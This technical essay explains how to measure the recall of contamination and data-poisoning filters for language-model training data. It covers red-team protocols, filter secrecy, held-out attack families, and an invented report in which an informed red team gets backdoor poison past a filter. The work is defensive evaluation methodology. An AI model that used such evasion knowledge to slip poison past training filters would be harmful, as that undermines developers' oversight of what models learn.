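A question is "clean" if less than 20% of its pieces appear in the collection, "suspicious" from 20% to just under 80%, and "dirty" at 80% or more. For example, a question with 9 of its 30 pieces in the collection scores 30%, so it is suspicious. If the collection contains an exact copy of the question, the score is 100%, but a thorough paraphrase could score zero. The pieces can come from different pages, so a question full of stock phrases might look suspicious even if nobody has copied it.

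Xu and colleagues found non-trivial contamination in 12 of the 24 benchmarks, with a rate of up to 40% in SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. For tests like SQuAD, they searched for the passage the model has to read, not the question. SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a match may be the source article without any test question. These figures estimate how much of each benchmark is available online and do not measure how much of it a developer's filter would remove.

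### Why the number of removals is not recall

Developers often report how much contamination their filters found.

| Source | How the filter matched | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon* | Runs of 8 tokens for questions, then an extended match | 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | N-grams and embeddings, then a judge | 20,671 samples, matching 1,808 questions |
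| *FLUX* | N-grams | 243 documents |
| *daVinci-Prover* | Complete problem statements | 29 of 2,137 test problems |
| *L20-Edu-135M* | 13-grams and a second overlap test | 23 examples |

A low count can mean that the data is clean or that the filter misses most of the contamination. *FLUX* treats its count of 243 documents as evidence that contamination was negligible and calls the remaining data contamination-free. *L20-Edu-135M* more cautiously notes that its audit does not prove there was no contamination. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* concludes that contamination did not cause a gain in accuracy, because the gain persisted after the researchers removed everything that shared a 13-gram with the tests. This rules out long exact copies as the cause, but the model could still have learned from paraphrases.

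Differences between datasets are also hard to interpret. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a family of open models, lists the share of each fine-tuning dataset that decontamination removed. The share ranges from 17.41% for one multilingual collection to zero for several others, including one in varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language. If the filter relied on shared wording, it would have missed any test questions translated into Romansh.

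The Nemotron pipeline is more likely to find reworded questions. It removed 14,793 samples for supervised fine-tuning and 5,878 for reinforcement learning. These matched 6.0% of the test questions, from 22 of the 30 benchmarks. The number of removed samples doesn't determine how many the pipeline missed, which would be about 2,300 if its recall was 90% and about 186,000 if it was 10%.

### Recall on planted and native duplicates

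*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* also reports the judge's recall on planted questions. Nvidia's researchers generated over 10,000 variants of questions from two benchmarks, using 13 kinds of alteration that ranged from random character errors to paraphrases, translations and more abstract versions. They mixed these with a similar number of harmless texts on the same subjects. The judge identified 87.5% of the variants from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It flagged only one of the harmless texts.

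These figures may overstate how much contamination the complete pipeline removes. The paper attributes the detections to the judge, so the figures may not count variants that the search did not shortlist. If the search found 90% of the Terminal-Bench variants and the judge detected 87.5% of those, the combined recall would be about 79%. The pipeline also removes a sample only when the judge rates the contamination as severe, which could further reduce the share removed.

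The average could also hide very low catch rates on some types of alteration. If each of the 13 alterations supplied the same number of variants, a judge that caught all the variants from 11 of them and 19% from the other two would also average 87.5%. If those two were translations and abstract versions, the filter would do badly on a dataset where most leaks were of those two types.

The low number of false positives is encouraging, but it also depends on which harmless pairs the researchers planted. At one error in about 10,000, the judge would have wrongly flagged around 70 of 700,000 shortlisted pairs, a tiny fraction of the removals. The real pairs are probably harder to judge than the planted ones, because the search chose them for their similarity to a test question.

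The duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in the Olmo 3 data are native corruptions, so they allow a different test. The researchers reproduced several developers' published methods and counted the duplicate pairs each method removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-gram match, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Full Olmo 3 pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
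| Full Claude Opus 4.5 pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Code embeddings with a similarity of at least 0.8 | Not run | 0.20% |
| All methods combined, including two not shown | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Combined, the methods still missed 89% of the CodeForces duplicates and over 99% of the MBPP duplicates. The code-embedding filter removed more of the MBPP duplicates than the 13-gram match but fewer than the 50-character match, so a filter that compares embeddings can still miss the same task in a different form.

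The test put string matching at a disadvantage. The Olmo team had already decontaminated the data, which would have removed some of the copies that such filters find easily, and Spiesberger and colleagues were looking specifically for duplicates with different wording. Their figures therefore estimate recall on the contamination that standard filters tend to miss. These figures are not directly comparable with Nvidia's 79.1% and 87.5%, which come from planted examples and a different kind of filter.

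The researchers' test of their judge gives some idea of how a language model handles native duplicates. They labelled 190 pairs by hand and compared the judge's answers with their own. The judge flagged at least 96% of the pairs they had labelled exact or equivalent. When one problem was only a special case of the other, it flagged 83.5% of the MBPP pairs and 69.6% of the CodeForces pairs. It also flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs they had labelled unrelated, so they had a stronger model check the flagged pairs. The recall figures cover only pairs that the embedding search had found.

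### What counts as a leaked question

Every recall figure here depends on which training examples count as contamination. Yang and colleagues describe a GSM8K training question that differs from a test question only in the names and numbers. Both ask for two people's combined age, given how their ages will relate when a third person reaches a certain birthday. A model could learn the solution to the test question from the training question, but it could also learn how to solve age problems in general. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the training question counts as contamination.

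Filters differ in what they count as contamination. *daVinci-Prover* describes automatically confirming a match when the complete statement is the same and having people review approximate matches. Nvidia's judge counts a sample as contamination if it gives away the solution method, but not if it merely has a similar style. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, which includes more general problems with the same solution. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) goes further and includes any related material that could point the model towards the answer, such as discussions or fragments of solutions.

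Suppose a dataset contains 100 exact copies of test questions, 100 paraphrases, 300 versions with new numbers and 1,500 other problems that teach the same methods. A string matcher removes only the 100 exact copies. A pipeline with a judge removes those copies, 90 of the paraphrases, 150 of the versions with new numbers and 150 of the other problems.

| What counts as contamination | Total | Recall of string matcher | Recall of judge pipeline |
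|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Copies and paraphrases | 200 | 50% | 95% |
| Those and versions with new numbers | 500 | 20% | 68% |
| Those and problems with the same method | 2,000 | 5% | 24.5% |

The string matcher's recall falls from 100% to 5% across the rows as the definition of contamination broadens, though neither filter changes. The definition also affects the pipeline's precision. If only copies and paraphrases count, 300 of its 490 removals are false positives and its precision is 39%. Under the broadest definition, all 490 are correct.

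A developer could decide which examples count as leaked by testing which ones inflate scores. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded duplicates of half the MuSR questions, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Fine-tuning on the most similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed its accuracy. In a more realistic test, with about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples, accuracy on the half without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points. This supports counting an example as leaked if it shares a test question's logic, even when the wording differs.

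It's less clear whether the models had learned something useful. Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective stories stayed flat, which suggests the models had mainly learned to do well on MuSR. But Olmo 3 scored 28% on that benchmark, where guessing gives about 24%, so the stories may have been too hard for it to show any improvement.

The case for a broad definition is weaker for MBPP. Reworded duplicates raised accuracy by only 2 points on the questions they duplicated and by 7 points on the others, so their effect was not much like that of leaked answers. Under the broad definition, every question in MBPP has leaked, including the exercise on flattening a nested list. A filter with perfect recall on such duplicates would remove a lot of ordinary code that a programming model needs to learn from.

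## Measuring recall against a red team and reporting the result

Planting known types of corruption measures average recall on those types. To estimate worst-case recall, a developer needs a red team, people who try to get working poison past the filter. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain why random testing can't replace a red team. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may succeed. Their advice is about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a finished model, but much of it also applies to poison, since both kinds of attacker may study the defence.

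### The red-team protocol

The developer first states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, because nobody can test a robustness claim that has no stated limits. The developer then freezes the filter, as in a planted test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete. If the developer changes the filter in response to the test, the old result no longer applies and the red team has to attack the new version.

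People other than the filter's builders should also attack it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, so a standard set of attacks cannot replace the red team.

The red team also needs a reason to keep trying. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which 127 paid workers tried to make language models break their instructions, usually for a bounty of $510. They succeeded on 36% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 12% against a more robust version. They averaged 33 attempts per task against the original and 52 against the robust version, so the lower success rate was not due to less effort. A report on a filter should also state the red team's effort, so that readers can judge whether high recall is due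 to a weak attempt.

The developer gives the red team knowledge in steps.

| Step | What the red team knows about the filter |
|---|---|
| No knowledge | Nothing |
| Type of filter | A general description, such as "a classifier combined with outlier detection" |
| Query access | The same, plus the filter's decisions on a fixed number of submitted examples |
| Full details | The code, weights, threshold and development data |

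An attacker who knows more can still use any attack that requires less knowledge, so recall should never rise from one step to the next. If it does, the red team has missed something, and the developer should carry the lower figure forward.

A single team has to work through the steps from least to most knowledge, because it cannot forget what it has learned. Banerjee and Aarne suggest the opposite order for attacks on AI developers, starting with full access and long deadlines, then removing advantages. This order requires a new team at each step, but the developer learns early whether the filter can withstand a well-informed attacker. The developer also learns how much it has to withhold before attacks start to fail.

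The red team's budget should cap the number of poisoned examples, the number of queries, the working time and the computing power. Queries need a cap because they can replace planted examples. Suppose a filter judges each example separately, always gives the same answer, and catches 99% of an attacker's poison. Without queries, the attacker has to plant about 25,000 examples for 250 to survive. With 25,000 queries, the attacker can find about 250 examples that pass and plant only those. Recall on the planted examples is then zero, although the filter has not changed.

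An attacker with a copy of the filter can query it as many times as their computing power allows. Recall is then not very informative, and it is more useful to measure how much work it takes to find poison that passes the filter and whether that poison still changes the model.

The red team has to show that its poison works when there is no filter. The developer can require, for example, an attack success rate of at least 80% after training on the unfiltered data. Without this rule, the team could submit harmless text, which the filter would rightly keep, and claim to have beaten the filter. A milder version of this problem occurred in the *TraceGuard* tests, where changes that cut recall to 1% also left the attack barely working.

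At each step, the developer reports the filter's recall and the attack success rate after training on the filtered data. As a control, the developer also reports the attack success rate after training on data from which the same number of examples were removed at random. If the attack succeeds equally often in both cases, the filter's choice of examples gave no protection, even if its recall was high.

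The red team will usually try many versions of an attack and submit the best one, so some of its apparent success may be luck. If the filter's true recall is 90% on each of 20 versions, and the team tests each version with 100 independent examples, the lowest measured recall will average about 84%. The team should write new examples using the version it chose, and the developer should report recall on those.

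The best attack can also depend on the target, such as the behaviour an attacker wants. Suppose recall on one attack is 60% for target A and 100% for target B, while recall on another attack is the reverse. Each attack has an average recall of 80%, but an attacker who uses the better one for each target faces a recall of only 60%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends the equivalent for images, taking the best attack on each image before averaging.

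Banerjee and Aarne recommend running red-team exercises on separate test systems, since poisoning a real training run could ruin a model and waste millions of dollars in computing. They are unsure how to test pretraining attacks, because the effects of pretraining poison also have to persist through all the later training. A developer can measure the filter's recall on pretraining poison directly, but may have to estimate attack success from smaller models.

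### Freezing one side at a time

A red-team test gives the recall of one version of a filter. Davidson's research note for Forethought, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), describes how to improve a defence through repeated tests. The note, which Davidson calls rough, covers audits of the trained model as well as data filters. The red team wins if its model misbehaves in deployment and the defenders, or "blue team", have not detected the attack.

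The blue team first sets up the best current defences and freezes them. The red team then attacks, gaining more access until it succeeds. At first, it might only be able to insert large amounts of poison at any point in training. It might then be allowed to test its poison repeatedly against the frozen defences, and finally to examine the model's internals partway through training. When an attack succeeds, the red team freezes it and the blue team revises its defences. If the blue team can reliably stop the attack, the red team starts again. Otherwise, the blue team gets an extra advantage, such as keeping its algorithms secret.

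Each round produces two recall figures, which mean different things. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Recall |
|---|---|
| Original filter on known attacks | 98% |
| Red team adapts to the filter | 35% |
| Developer adapts to the red team's attack | 97% |
| Red team adapts to the revised filter | 60% |

The 97% shows that the developer has fixed a known weakness. The 60% is the better estimate of the revised filter's worst-case recall, because the red team adapted its attack after the revision. If the developer stopped after the third stage and reported 97%, the figure would measure recall against an attack that no informed attacker would still use.

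*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) reports that an adaptive attack on image classifiers did much better than the standard versions against every defence except one. That defence was also adaptive, and the attack had very little success against it. The result of a test can therefore depend on which side had the last chance to adjust.

In practice, the developer often moves last, because it can collect web pages, improve the filter, and then screen pages that an attacker can no longer change. But moving last helps a real developer less than it helps the blue team in the experiment, which gets to study the attack. A real developer usually doesn't know which examples are poison, so it can only make general improvements, while an attacker who knows the filter can design poison specifically for it. If contributors can submit data after learning how the current filter works, an attacker among them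 also gets the last move.

### Keeping the filter secret

Banerjee and Aarne argue that developers should keep their filters confidential, because attackers who don't understand a filter will find it harder to design poisoned data that gets past it. In their fictional scenario, foreign agents break into an AI company's systems, work out how its filters operate, and fill public code repositories with text that gets through. They propose dividing the filter among separate teams, which would limit what one insider could reveal, but they concede that this would reduce productivity and filter quality.

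In the example with 250 survivors, keeping the filter secret forces the attacker to plant 25,000 examples. Planting that many takes more work than planting 250 and gives the developer more chances to notice the campaign.

The opposing view is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows its design. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) warns that once secrecy fails, the whole system's robustness is at risk. A filter's design is hard to keep secret for long because employees leave, intruders copy files, and published datasets reveal which examples passed.

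Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may rely on a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot learn it by querying the system. A filter's complete design usually meets neither condition, unlike an encryption key, which meets both. A random choice made anew for each run comes closer. Suppose a developer has three filters and secretly picks one at random after collecting the data. If 90% of an attacker's poison would pass the first filter and 5% would pass each of the others, average recall is 67%. But there is still a one in three chance that 90% of the poison gets through, and any poison that can pass all three filters gets through whichever one the developer picks.

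A developer can reasonably keep a filter secret and still measure its recall against a red team that knows the design. If the threat includes insiders or governments, that recall figure should be the one held to the target. Secrecy then adds protection while it lasts, and the developer knows how much will remain after a leak.

| Red team's knowledge | What the recall figure describes | When it stops applying |
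|---|---|---|
| None | Poison from people who ignore the filter | When an attacker learns what kind of filter it is |
| Type of filter | Poison from people who have read a general description | When details leak or attackers can see which examples survive |
| A stated number of queries | Poison from people who can test that many examples | When attackers get more queries or a copy of the filter |
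| Full details | Poison from insiders, or from anyone after a leak | When the filter changes or somebody finds a better attack |

Carlini and colleagues consider it the bare minimum to test against an attacker who knows nothing about the defense. A filter's recall against such an attacker is a useful baseline, but it isn't enough to support a claim that the filter is secure.

Banerjee and Aarne want to classify the results of government red-team exercises so that attackers can't use them as guides, but share anonymised lessons with other companies. A developer can often publish recall figures and the red team's budget without publishing the poison or the method.

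### Why a better attacker may exist

Let *A* be the set of all attacks within the stated limits, and *r*(*a*) the filter's recall on attack *a*. Worst-case recall is the minimum of *r*(*a*) over *A*. A red team tries only some of these attacks, *T*, and

min over *A* of *r*(*a*) ≤ min over *T* of *r*(*a*)

The red team's result is an upper bound on worst-case recall, because the filter could catch less of another attack's data. To account for sampling error, the developer should report the upper end of the confidence interval as the bound. If recall on the red team's best attack has a 95% interval from 33% to 49%, the developer can claim that worst-case recall is at most about 49%, but not that it is at least 33%.

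In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) use the term "obscurity" for the gap between a model's true worst-case risk and the risk that a particular attacker reveals. They found large gaps when they ran stronger attacks on published image defences. One defence's accuracy fell from 75% to below 10%, and another's fell from 75% to zero. A third, trained on adversarial examples, stayed close to its original 47%. Testing with a stronger attack can therefore show that a reported result was wrong or give more reason to trust it.

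Recording recall throughout the exercise gives some idea of how close the bound might be. If the lowest recall was 80% after one week, 60% after two and 41% after six, with no sign of levelling off, a longer exercise would probably have lowered it further. If it instead stayed at 41% for the last four weeks, the team may have found the filter's main weakness or just run out of ideas. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar check for automated attacks, doubling the number of search steps to see whether the attack improves.

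A lower bound on recall requires a proof. For example, a correctly implemented string matcher that removes every document sharing 13 consecutive words with a test question will catch every exact copy of a question at least 13 words long. The guarantee does not cover reworded copies. According to Carlini and colleagues, proofs for neural networks are also narrow, usually covering only small changes to the specific examples checked.

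### Attacks held out from development

A filter may do well against a red team because its developer has already seen the attacks in the test. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence only on the attacks used to train it, and against counting several nearly identical attacks as a varied test. Testing on new examples of a familiar attack shows whether the filter recognises that attack. To find out whether it generalises to other kinds of attack, the developer has to hold out a whole family of attacks that work in a similar way to each other.

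With five families, the developer can build the filter five times, leaving out a different family each time and measuring recall on it. Suppose recall on every family is at least 97% when the filter's training data includes that family, but 95%, 91%, 88%, 52% and 20% when each is held out. The average held-out recall is 69%, and the two low figures show that the filter can miss about half, or even four fifths, of the poison from an unfamiliar family. Five families are too few to predict recall on a sixth with any precision, however many examples each contains.

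The developer should also hold out at least one family until the filter is final. If the developer adjusts the filter after seeing the result on that family, it is no longer held out. Even a held-out family tests only generalisation, because its designers did not have this filter in mind, so the developer still needs a red team to estimate worst-case recall.

### Averages over randomly chosen targets

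Attack success rates can also mislead when they average over different targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that make an image classifier misclassify one particular image. The attacker slightly alters up to 1% of the training images without changing their labels.

They ran one such attack, gradient matching, on 100 aeroplane photographs from CIFAR-10. For each photograph, they tried to make the model misclassify it as each of the nine other classes, with eight trials per combination of photograph and class. The average success rate was 78.94%, but that average describes many combinations poorly. The attack succeeded in every trial for 58.67% of the 900 combinations, and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17.44% of them. *MetaPoison* (2020) had already reported that an older attack's success varied greatly between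 aeroplane images.

Xu and colleagues looked for a way to predict which images would be hard to attack. They trained 100 models on clean data and recorded how often the models labelled each test image correctly during training. Images labelled correctly more often were usually harder to attack. For aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 images labelled correctly most often and 93.83% of the time on the 50 labelled correctly least often.

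The difference became clearer when there was less poison. These are the average success rates for pictures of dogs.

| Poison in the training data | Most consistent images | Least consistent images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

The experiment did not include a filter, but it suggests that the same recall could protect some targets much more than others. A filter with 90% recall would reduce 1% poison to about 0.1%. If the surviving examples worked as well as an attack designed for 0.1% poison, success would fall to 26% for the consistent images but only to 66% for the others.

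The prediction method separates extreme cases better than ordinary ones. Among 200 randomly chosen images of one class, its scores had a correlation of only −0.144 with the success of gradient matching. The method also failed on TinyImageNet, which has more classes and fewer images of each. In one test there, the least consistent images were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues think the models had not learned those classes well enough for the scores to be reliable.

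One recommendation is to judge an attack by its success on the hardest targets and to concentrate protection on the most vulnerable ones. For a filter, the relevant targets depend on how freely the attacker can choose among them. An attacker with many options will pick an easy target, so a low average success rate offers little reassurance, while one who needs to change a particular answer has to accept its difficulty. A red-team report should therefore give the range of success rates across targets as well as the average.

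### A worked report for an invented filter

This example is invented, including the filter, the red team and all the results. The filter screens fine-tuning data with a classifier and a dataset-level outlier detector. The developer froze version 3 of the filter and planted 3,000 poisoned examples of four known types, each from its own template, in 60 runs of 50 examples. Recall varied no more between runs than chance would explain, so the developer calculated Wilson intervals.

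| Type of poison | Planted | Removed | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by gibberish | 1,500 | 1,497 | 99.8% | 99.4% to 99.9% |
| Trigger followed by unsafe advice | 1,000 | 985 | 98.5% | 97.5% to 99.1% |
| Trigger followed by insecure code | 400 | 380 | 95.0% | 92.4% to 96.7% |
| Biased answers without a trigger | 100 | 78 | 78.0% | 68.9% to 85.0% |
| All types | 3,000 | 2,940 | 98.0% | 97.4% to 98.4% |

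Half the planted examples were of the easiest type. If the developer had planted equal numbers of each type and recall on each had stayed the same, overall recall would have been about 93%. When the developer rebuilt the filter without any biased answers in its training data, it caught only 31 of the 100 (23% to 41%).

The filter removed 1,200 of 100,000 clean examples, a false positive rate of 1.2% (1.1% to 1.3%). Among 2,000 clean examples about computer security, it removed 140, or 7% (6.0% to 8.2%).

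A separate team of four then spent six weeks attacking the filter. The team could plant 500 examples among the 100,000 clean ones and, from the third step on, query the filter 1,000 times. At the last step, it had full details of the filter but not the developer's dataset, so it could not predict all of the outlier detector's decisions. The developer ran the team's best attack from each step ten times, each time with new poisoned examples, a new sample of clean data and a different target behaviour. The intervals reflect the variation between runs.

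| Red team's knowledge | Recall (95% interval) | Success without filter | Success after random removal | Success after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% (97% to 99%) | 94% | 94% | 3% |
| Type of filter | 86% (82% to 90%) | 92% | 93% | 21% |
| 1,000 queries | 62% (55% to 69%) | 90% | 89% | 58% |
| Full details | 41% (33% to 49%) | 88% | 87% | 74% |

Models trained on clean data showed the target behaviours 1% of the time. Against the attack with full details, the filter lowered the average success rate by only 13 percentage points compared with removing data at random. Success rates after filtering ranged from 35% to 97% across the ten behaviours, so the filter gave almost no protection against some of them. Recall was still falling in the sixth week.

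This evidence supports the following statement:

"At a false positive rate of 1.2%, version 3 removed 98% of planted poison of four known types. But a four-person team with full details of the filter cut recall to 41% in six weeks, using poison that still worked 74% of the time after filtering. Worst-case recall within these limits is therefore at most about 49%."

The shorter claim, "the filter removes 98% of poison", applies a correct figure from the same report to all poison, although it was measured on one mix of known attacks. It also omits how much clean data the filter removes. A developer who believed the claim would expect an attacker to plant 50 examples for each one that had to survive, but an attacker using the red team's final attack would need to plant only about 1.7.
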